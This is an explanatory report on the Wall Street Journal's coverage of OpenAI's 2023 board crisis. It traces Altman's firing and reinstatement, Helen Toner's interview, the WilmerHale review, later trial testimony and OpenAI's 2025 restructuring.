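# Meghan Bobrowsky's Wall Street Journal reporting on OpenAI's leadership turmoil

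## Meghan Bobrowsky, the Journal's team and the five days at OpenAI

Meghan Bobrowsky is a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal. In December 2023 she and a colleague, Deepa Seetharaman, interviewed Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who had fired Sam Altman as chief executive the month before. Altman got his job back within five days, and Toner lost her board seat.

The interview matters mainly because the directors had explained so little. They accused Altman of not being candid with the board but gave no example to the public or to the company's own executives. OpenAI's founders had placed a board with a public mission above the investors, and in November 2023 that board used its power against Altman, who had helped design the arrangement. Outsiders found it hard to judge whether the board had good reason while its members kept silent.

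Bobrowsky graduated from Scripps College in California and worked at The Student Life, the student newspaper of the Claremont Colleges, in posts from video editor to editor-in-chief. Bobrowsky then interned at seven other organisations, including the San Francisco Chronicle, the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer, before a technology news internship at the Journal. The paper hired Bobrowsky as a technology reporter in San Francisco in September 2021 (Ahmed, 2021, *WSJ hires Bobrowsky as tech reporter*). In December 2024 it assigned Bobrowsky to cover Meta, the parent company of Facebook (Roush, 2024, *WSJ taps Bobrowsky to cover Meta*), which led to later stories on Meta's hiring of AI researchers. Seetharaman had been the Journal's lead reporter on Facebook before moving to AI. She spent a decade at the paper and now works for Reuters, according to her biography at the National Press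 Foundation.

### The nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do tasks better than most humans, would benefit everyone. Training its models cost billions of dollars, so in 2019 Altman created a for-profit arm that could accept outside money. Microsoft invested $13 billion, and the venture firm Thrive Capital became another large backer. OpenAI promised these investors a share of the profits but gave them no control.

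The nonprofit's directors kept control. Directors have a fiduciary duty, meaning they must legally act in the interest of the organisation they serve. In most technology companies that means looking after the shareholders, whose representatives often sit on the board, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's stated purpose. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, published the weekend of the firing, described two further safeguards: only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any time, and Altman held no equity. The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

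The same story described Microsoft as owning 49% of the for-profit arm. Microsoft later said that it owned no stake and was only entitled to a share of the profits. The difference hardly matters for the events of that November, since OpenAI's largest backer had no vote either way.

Six people sat on the nonprofit board when the crisis began. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, were two of them. The other four voted to fire Altman:

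- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder;
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also held a post at the Rand Corporation, a policy research organisation;
- Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had shrunk from nine members to six over the previous year with the departures of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in OpenAI; Shivon Zilis, an executive at the brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Four votes were now enough for a majority, which would have taken five on the nine-member board.

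### From 17 to 22 November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he was attending a Formula One race, and Sutskever told him he was fired. *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, 2023) gives the fullest early account of the day. At 12:19 p.m. the four directors also removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) said in its public statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said Brockman would stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers then resigned too. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

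At a 2 p.m. staff meeting, an employee asked whether they would ever find out what Altman had done. Sutskever said no. The executives then got the rest of the board on a call and spent about 40 minutes pressing for examples. The directors declined, citing legal reasons.

**Saturday 18 November.** Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and that it involved no malfeasance. Microsoft and Thrive Capital were by now helping to organise Altman's return. Altman had flown home to San Francisco, where executives gathered at his house to plan it. Murati was among them, so the board's own choice as interim chief was working to reverse the board's decision. (Her earlier complaints about Altman became public only later.)

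On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to OpenAI's offices on a guest pass to negotiate. Both sides accepted Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as a possible new director. They could not agree on whether Altman would return as chief executive, and he also wanted the existing directors to leave. Late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had argued for developing AI more slowly. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, as Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

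On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. The Journal counted more than 700 signatures from about 770 employees. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, put the number at 747, or 97%, by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors still resisting.

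The lopsided count partly reflected employees' opinion of Altman, but they also had money at stake. Before the firing, they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of almost $90 billion, roughly triple the figure from earlier in the year, and Altman's removal froze the sale. The letter shows that nearly everyone wanted him back, but it is little evidence of whether he had been candid with the board, which most of the signatories were in no position to know.

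Talks continued on Tuesday 21 November. Shear had threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the affair from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late that evening in California, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

Most readers learned the terms on the morning of Wednesday 22 November. In *Sam Altman returning to OpenAI as CEO*, Seetharaman and Dotan reported a new initial board without three of the four directors who had removed Altman. Taylor would chair it, the economist Larry Summers would join, and D'Angelo would keep his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an independent investigation of the events behind his firing, which the law firm WilmerHale later carried out. Shear said he was "deeply pleased".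 In *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*, Chloe Taylor (2023) put his term at around three days, but it ran from late Sunday to late Tuesday, which is closer to two.

A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI formally confirmed Altman as chief executive, returned Murati to her old post and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board, Rachel Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg.

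### Who wrote the Journal's stories

Seetharaman and Berber Jin wrote the Journal's first report of the firing. Keach Hagey joined them for the weekend story on the investors, the long reconstruction of the ouster, and the report on the staff revolt, *OpenAI’s Path Ahead Is Unclear as Employees Threaten to Quit* (Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey, 2023). Tom Dotan contributed to all three, and Corinne Ramey to the reconstruction. Seetharaman wrote the news of Altman's return with Dotan, and an article about effective altruism with Robert McMillan. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and it has funded much work on AI risk. Toner had once worked for a funder close to the movement, and Altman's side blamed the movement's influence for the board's decision.

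None of these stories credits Bobrowsky, either in the byline or among the contributors listed at the end. Bobrowsky is also absent from the credits of *Artificial*, a Wall Street Journal podcast series from early 2024. Its last episode retold the firing and named Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey as the reporters who had investigated it. Newspapers do not credit everyone who helps with a story, so Bobrowsky may have contributed, but the credits give no basis for attributing the crisis stories to Bobrowsky. Bobrowsky's first publicly credited work on the OpenAI story is the Toner interview.

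### What a reader can check

The Journal's reporters drew on documents, named sources and anonymous sources. A reader without the reporters' contacts can verify much more from some of these than from others.

Documents are the easiest to check. OpenAI's statement of 17 November is still on its website, and anyone can compare the Journal's quotations with it. The Journal said that it had "viewed" the directors' Sunday night message to staff, but readers had to trust its reporters to pick out the parts that mattered. In that message, the directors stood by their decision and said it was "not about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances".

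Lightcap's note to staff also ruled out safety as the cause, but that doesn't prove the claim was true. He was writing the morning after the directors had refused to give the executives any specifics, so he was hardly an independent witness to their motives. The Journal's weekend story reported weeks of tension over OpenAI's fast commercial expansion, which some directors thought was at odds with its founding charter. The two accounts could both be right if the quarrel over products was real but did not decide the vote. The Journal said it could not determine the exact reason.

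Readers can consider what a named source stood to gain. Vinod Khosla told *Artificial* that within a day he was convinced OpenAI had a "kooky board", and the podcast disclosed that he was the company's first venture investor, with $50 million in it. But people speaking under their own names are careful. Toner spoke on the record for the same episode and repeatedly declined to answer questions. When the host asked why the board had fired Altman, she cited the investigation then under way and pointed to what news outlets had already reported about his behaviour.

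Most of the inside detail therefore came from "people familiar with the matter", the Journal's phrase for sources it does not name. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin based their reconstruction on interviews with more than a dozen people in and around OpenAI. That is a respectable number, though people who spent the weekend in the same few rooms may be repeating one another. Variations in the phrase often show which side a source was on. People "familiar with the board's thinking" described a slow loss of trust with no single cause. People familiar with the executives, who were trying to get Altman reinstated, said the directors had claimed he was too deft for them to give even one example, so this is the board's position as recounted by its opponents.

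*Artificial* later cast doubt on that claim, reporting that Sutskever had brought the other directors a list of roughly 20 incidents in which, he said, Altman had misled executives. If that is right, the directors had examples in November and chose not to share them. The executives may have reported the conversation accurately and still left readers with the wrong idea of what the board knew.

Some accounts from unnamed sources can be compared with public documents. In the reconstruction, executives warn the directors that their actions could bring the company down, and Toner replies, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." The employees' letter contains nearly the same words but attributes them to the board as a whole. The remark is therefore fairly well supported, but what Toner meant by it is less clear, because the letter came from people demanding her resignation and the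 Journal did not say who had described the exchange. Her side did not appear until her December interview with Bobrowsky and Seetharaman.

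## The December 2023 interview with Helen Toner

*The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky, 2023) gives Toner's version of Altman's firing. The Journal published it on 7 December, two weeks after Altman returned. Kanebridge News republished the story under Bobrowsky's byline alone, but Bobrowsky's post on X also credits Seetharaman.

The article is short, and Toner is the source for less of it than readers would expect from the headline. She explains what the board was trying to do, but most of the account of what Altman did comes from unnamed sources.

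### What Toner said and what she would not say

Toner told the Journal that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him, not because of safety. She said they wanted to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She had given the same explanation on X when she left the board, writing that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors did not want to slow its work. Robison (2023) quoted that post in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Fortune's coverage of the interview.

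Toner also discussed effective altruism. She had been active in the movement and had worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, but by 2023 she was distancing herself from it. In 2021 she had taken over her board seat from Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy, whose wife co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Altman welcomed her at the time and praised her emphasis on safety.

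Toner would not say what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust or whether she would have done anything differently, and she did not answer questions about her own dealings with him. Bilawal Sidhu, who interviewed her the following spring for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), said Toner had been advised to keep quiet while OpenAI's investigation was open.

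### The October paper and the attempt to remove her

The only incident that Bobrowsky's article describes in any detail began with a paper that Toner and her co-authors published in October 2023 at CSET, the Georgetown centre where she worked. The paper was about how policymakers can credibly show their intentions on AI and judge those of others. Its summary is about rival states and the danger of accidental escalation, but one passage compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They wrote that ChatGPT's launch had pushed large technology companies to rush out their own products, and that Anthropic had avoided feeding the hype by holding its chatbot back.

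Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* cites an email, first reported by The New York Times, in which Altman wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". His complaint was reasonable, because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and most companies would object to a director who praised a competitor during an inquiry. But Toner's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which did not require her to speak well of the company's products.

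Altman then did himself more damage. People familiar with the situation told the Journal that he approached other directors separately and tried to persuade each to remove Toner. Some of them later compared notes and concluded that he had given one director the misleading impression that another wanted Toner gone. Removing her would have taken four votes, so even with Brockman's support, Altman would have needed two of the remaining three directors. A false belief about one colleague's opinion could therefore have decided the outcome.

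The Journal's sources said that several directors already doubted Altman's honesty, and that this episode added to a series of actions that had worn down their trust. They did not claim that it caused the firing. Before his reinstatement, Altman offered to apologise to Toner for his behaviour over the paper but then did not, according to people familiar with the matter.

A named witness has since supported this anonymous account. The New York Times had identified McCauley as the director whose views Altman misrepresented. In spring 2026 she testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a press report on the trial, said she discussed a pattern of Altman misleading the board, including lying to another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner. McCauley knew whether she wanted Toner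 removed, but would have known only second-hand what Altman told the other director. Her testimony is still much better evidence than the Journal could offer in 2023.

### The dispute over fiduciary duty

The interview also gave Toner's explanation of the remark that had made her notorious among OpenAI's staff. The exchange went roughly as follows.

1. During the employee revolt, a lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors that firing Altman could lead to the company's collapse. By Toner's account the lawyer went further: if the company fell apart the directors would be in breach of their fiduciary duties, so it would be illegal for them not to resign immediately.
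2. Toner gave her reply about consistency with the mission, which startled some of the executives in the room. The employees' letter made it a remark about "allowing the company to be destroyed", which sounds more like a plan.
3. In December she told the Journal that she had taken the warning as an "intimidation tactic". She had meant that the mission does not, by definition, require OpenAI to go on existing. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

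The article does not name the lawyer or give the lawyer's side, so the claim about illegality rests on Toner alone.

Under the 2023 structure, Toner was right about the principle. OpenAI's articles of incorporation committed the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out during the later fight over restructuring that building AGI is not itself the mission. An organisation with that purpose could in theory serve it by closing down. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article on Columbia Law School's blog, defended the directors on similar grounds, arguing that their duty was to judge whether Altman was running the company to advance its legal purposes. It is hard to see how that duty could have required them to resign immediately because the staff objected.

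The lawyer could have made a better argument than the one Toner reported. Directors owe a duty of care as well as loyalty, and the nonprofit pursued its mission through the for-profit arm. Had OpenAI collapsed that week, most of its researchers would probably have gone on building the same systems at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. A collapse might be consistent with the mission in principle, but this one would have moved the work out of the nonprofit's control. Toner doesn't address this in her explanation, although her remark about keeping the company going suggests that she and the others saw the danger.

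Nobody tested the question in court. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, but the directors settled within days. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence* in the Harvard Law Review's survey *Developments in the Law* attributed Altman's return to Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce. In a letter to California's attorney general, the advocacy group Public Citizen endorsed Toner's view of the board's job and concluded from her removal that the nonprofit had become the subordinate partner.

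### How readers took the interview

Vinod Khosla's attack appears in the article itself, but he wrote it during the crisis, not in response to the interview. In an essay for the technology publication The Information, he mocked Toner's job title as the kind that gives a "false sense of understanding" of entrepreneurship. He also wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. These criticisms concern the directors' competence and beliefs, not the claim that Altman had misled them.

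The stronger complaint was that Toner still gave no specifics. Al-Sibai wrote in the online magazine Futurism that the public did not know what Altman had supposedly been dishonest about. This was fair, because readers in December 2023 had only one reported incident to judge by. The account came from unnamed sources, and Toner was the injured party in it.

Some coverage also changed the Journal's account. Al-Sibai understood Toner to suggest that the lawyer had forced her to resign, but Toner had described resisting the lawyer's demand. Robison, citing the Journal, wrote that Toner and Altman had clashed frequently since 2021, but the republished article says only that they had clashed before the firing.

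### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, the day after the interview appeared. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors, oversaw the review. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that a loss of trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing, and that the directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and reasons.

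According to the summary, the firing did not stem from worries about safety, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but they had hurried, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

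So WilmerHale supported Toner's December account of the motive and rejected the idea that the directors had overstepped their authority. It also gave the directors' critics a strong argument about process. The summary leaves out whether Altman had misled anyone. The phrase "did not mandate" also leaves open whether the board had good reason to dismiss him, even if it was not obliged to.

OpenAI never released a full report, and one may not exist. OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report, but Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, said the review had not produced a written one.

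### The podcast and the replies

Toner gave her examples on The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She offered four illustrations:

- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
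- He gave them inaccurate information, on several occasions, about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.
- After her paper came out, he lied to other directors in order to push her off the board.

Toner said that the paper's content had nothing to do with the firing, and that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman when he campaigned against her. Two executives had also brought the directors complaints that autumn, with screenshots.

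Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. In a statement to the programme, quoted in Tong's *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not motivated the board, but he did not address any of her examples there.

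Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, noted that Toner and McCauley had just argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot govern themselves under the pressure of profit. The two also complained that OpenAI had kept the investigation's report from employees and the public. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that commissioning an outside review had been their first step as directors, and they relied on the review's finding about safety.

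The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that this missed the point, because the old board had never claimed an immediate safety problem. It had accused Altman of a lack of candor. Taylor and Summers did not use that word, and they left out the review's finding of a breakdown in trust. Marcus was right about the omission, but he went too far in concluding that Altman's conduct must have contributed to the breakdown, because the published summary does not say who was to blame for it.

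A contributor to LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, wrote the most careful assessment of the podcast. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* takes her claims one by one. The contributor, who disclosed owning Microsoft and Nvidia shares, was not much impressed, and considered the ChatGPT claim true but perhaps minor because the underlying model had been available to developers since March 2022 and OpenAI's staff did not expect a hit. In one employee betting pool, the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. OpenAI said that it had put the Startup Fund in Altman's name temporarily and that he had no financial interest in it. The contributor wrote that the claim about safety processes "could be a big deal", but Toner had given no details or documents.

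The author also rejected Toner's statement that the start-up investor Y Combinator had fired Altman from an earlier job. Toner stated this as fact, but it is disputed. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham said Altman had agreed to leave after being asked to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. One commenter replied that agreeing to such an ultimatum still amounts to being fired.

The evaluation needs updating on the attempt to remove Toner. It called the evidence equivocal, partly because Toner was then the only named person accusing Altman of lying about the attempt, and partly because at least five directors had presumably read WilmerHale's report and kept Altman. McCauley's testimony resolves the first objection. The second is weaker if WilmerHale wrote no report, since those directors may have relied on briefings.

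Toner repeated parts of her account under oath in a video deposition, which the court played in May 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she again described the board as routinely uninformed. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported her testimony that a "pattern of behavior" had led to the firing, rather than any single act. Her story has been consistent since 2023, although that alone does not show that her judgement of Altman was fair.

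### Trust or safety?

Toner's claim that the firing was about trust and not safety is accurate about the directors' motive. Nobody has shown that the directors fired Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous. Three of her four examples would worry any company's board.

The inaccurate information about safety processes is harder to classify. Toner said it left the board with basically no way to know how well those processes were working. If so, the directors could not have had a well-founded opinion about safety either way, and their lack of a specific safety concern is not very reassuring. Toner had hinted at this connection between trust and safety in December, when she told the Journal that dismissing Altman over trust fitted the board's duty to see that AI is built responsibly. WilmerHale's finding established only what the directors were thinking about when they voted,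 but Taylor and Summers treated it as settling whether the old board had grounds to worry about safety. Toner did not supply the evidence needed to judge how serious the inaccuracies were, including the disputed approvals for GPT-4 that other witnesses described later.

### The nonprofit's control since 2025

OpenAI's restructuring has since given this distinction some legal weight. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside its investors' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation took a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and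 Microsoft held roughly 27%.

The Foundation kept a good deal of formal power. It alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the other main conditions: the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety and security issues the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of stockholders.

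They have more latitude on other matters. Not For Private Gain had warned that the new company's directors, unlike those of the old structure, would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

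If the company's directors lost trust in a chief executive for the reasons WilmerHale described in 2024, then by WilmerHale's account the matter would not concern safety or security. The directors could therefore weigh the cost to investors, which the nonprofit board of 2023 had no duty to do. They might instead decide that candor about safety processes is itself a safety issue, a term that OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) does not define. The agreement does require directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

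Most of the Foundation's directors are in that position. Summers resigned in November 2025 after his emails with Jeffrey Epstein were published (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

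That met the requirement for a second director independent of the company's board about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. The Foundation now has eleven directors, and only Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, are not also on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards, and of the four directors who fired him, only D'Angelo remains. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board still decides, Christiano and Kolter would need four more votes to overrule the company.

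## Mira Murati's role and the departures of 2024

When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, looked like one of his allies because she had spent her short time as interim chief executive trying to bring him back. Few people knew that her complaints had helped the directors decide to fire him.

At the staff meeting on the day Altman was fired, employees asked the executives when each had heard the news. Murati said the board had told her 12 hours before the announcement, while the others said they had learned only from the announcement. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him.

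In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati had written Altman a memo criticising his leadership and had later taken her concerns to the board, which weighed them in its decision to fire him. Through a lawyer, Murati denied contacting the board in order to get him fired. She told staff that individual directors had approached her and that she had given them "feedback" Altman had already heard from her. Her denial did not rule out that she had given the board reasons to dismiss him without campaigning for it, and later evidence suggests that this is roughly what happened.

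### What Murati told Altman and the board

Much of that evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in federal court in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury saw Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026, along with a list of complaints about Altman's management that she wrote on 30 September 2022 and apparently gave to him.

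*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from the list. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and goals produced "chaos and churn", and that Altman talked about focus while pressing everyone to do everything at once. She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because she kept hearing about them from other people. She made these criticisms more than a year before the firing, so she did not invent them afterwards to support the board's account, and Altman had probably heard them. It is unclear whether the list was the memo that The New York Times described.

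The Journal had already reported on Murati's complaint about Brockman in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about Altman, *The Optimist*. Brockman nominally reported to Murati but went around her to Altman. After Murati raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the excerpt, *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). He stopped when she made clear that she did not intend to share her feedback with the board.

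If that is right, Altman was discouraging a senior executive from talking to the people who supervised him, which is more serious than a chaotic management style. Murati's reported testimony was more general. She said Altman undermined her, set executives against one another and told different people opposite things. She described her criticism as "completely management related".

### Why she supported his return

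Toner also testified, in Field's account, that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own. But she said that after the firing Murati was "remarkably passive" and would not tell her team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

The directors had counted on Murati's support. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Hagey's excerpt that they kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect her, since so much of their information came from her. That explains their silence better than the "legal reasons" they gave at the time. But the silence lost them her support, because she and the other executives then turned on the board for explaining nothing.

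Mowshowitz also wrote that the directors did not tell even Murati why they had fired Altman. But she and Altman exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours around the time the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, and in one she told him the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She testified that she had pressed them for a fuller justification. Mowshowitz's account and her message could both be true if the explanation came late or did not satisfy her.

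By then she was plainly working against the board. She told Altman she hoped Satya Nadella could "help undo this", and she was the first to sign the employees' letter. In it, the employees complained that the directors had replaced her as interim chief executive against the company's interests, although Toner testified that Murati had not wanted the post unless the board could make its decision look legitimate.

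Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay in charge all along. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she testified, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This is consistent with her complaints, since an executive can find her boss deceptive and still think that firing him overnight will wreck the company. But the more than 700 employees who signed after her were judging the board without knowing that the first signatory had supplied part of its case.

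### Sutskever's documents

Hagey's excerpt gave the fullest description of the rest of that case. Sutskever told Toner that he had lost trust in Altman, partly because Altman played senior employees off against each other. According to thezvi's summary, Altman had promised the job of setting research direction to both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher. The summary says this led to months of lost work, and that Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman. He used Gmail to send Toner self-deleting PDFs with dozens of examples of what he considered lies and toxic behaviour by Altman. Screenshots from Murati's account on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, supported many of them.

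The trial confirmed that such a dossier existed. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported that lawyers in a deposition read from a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The Journal's podcast had mentioned a list of about 20 incidents, so the directors had more on paper than outsiders knew in early 2024. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

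Murati agreed under oath that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. Her testimony supports Sutskever's account less than it seems to, because she had supplied much of his material. That material reportedly included allegations about Altman's time at Y Combinator, which she could hardly have witnessed. Their accounts are better treated as overlapping than as independent.

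The excerpt also explained how the board found out that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. It began when a director overheard someone mention the $175 million fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Executives first called his ownership a temporary tax arrangement and later said the fund had been quicker to set up that way. Altman took no fees or share of the profits, so the changing explanation is a better reason for concern than the money.

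### The GPT-4 approvals

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models and features before release. Hagey's excerpt described three occasions on which Altman allegedly misled people about the board's work or failed to report that Microsoft had bypassed it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these allegations than for others.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the excerpt, recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the board had approved only one. Altman's claim may be one of the inaccuracies about safety processes that she mentioned without details on the podcast in 2024. No sworn testimony has surfaced that confirms or disputes this account, so it still depends on Hagey's reporting.

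Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman and Brockman did not mention the test during a six-hour board meeting, according to TBPN Digest, and an independent director heard about it in a hallway conversation afterwards. The press report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the red flags that led to the firing. Microsoft ran the test, so Altman's clearest failure was not telling the directors.

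The last incident has the best support. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. Hagey had reported the same dispute a year earlier, and Murati has now confirmed it under oath.

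Murati also said that she made sure the model went through the review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer depended on Molo's facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts the most important of them. She described a false statement that she caught before it could do any harm.

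### What the trial settled

OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not clear Altman of these accusations. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Altman had lied to colleagues.

Altman contested the accusations in court, saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy, and said he was unaware of some of the specific allegations. His intent therefore remains in dispute even where the events are fairly well established. For instance, he could have misunderstood a lawyer's advice about GPT-4 Turbo, although Murati did not accept that he had told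 her the truth.

Other testimony supported the directors' general complaint. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that senior staff had begun to copy his dishonesty. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, said the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication with them. Her account supports Toner's claim that the board was left out and suggests the directors minded at the time.

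None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. The reports of the trial also disagree in places. Khaleej Times reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos in her testimony to Musk. The Khaleej Times version is more likely, because Murati's 2022 list used the same word about work under Altman.

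### The safety researchers leave

Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and he left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Jan Leike had been leading the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike resigned soon after Sutskever and joined Anthropic. He wrote on X that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

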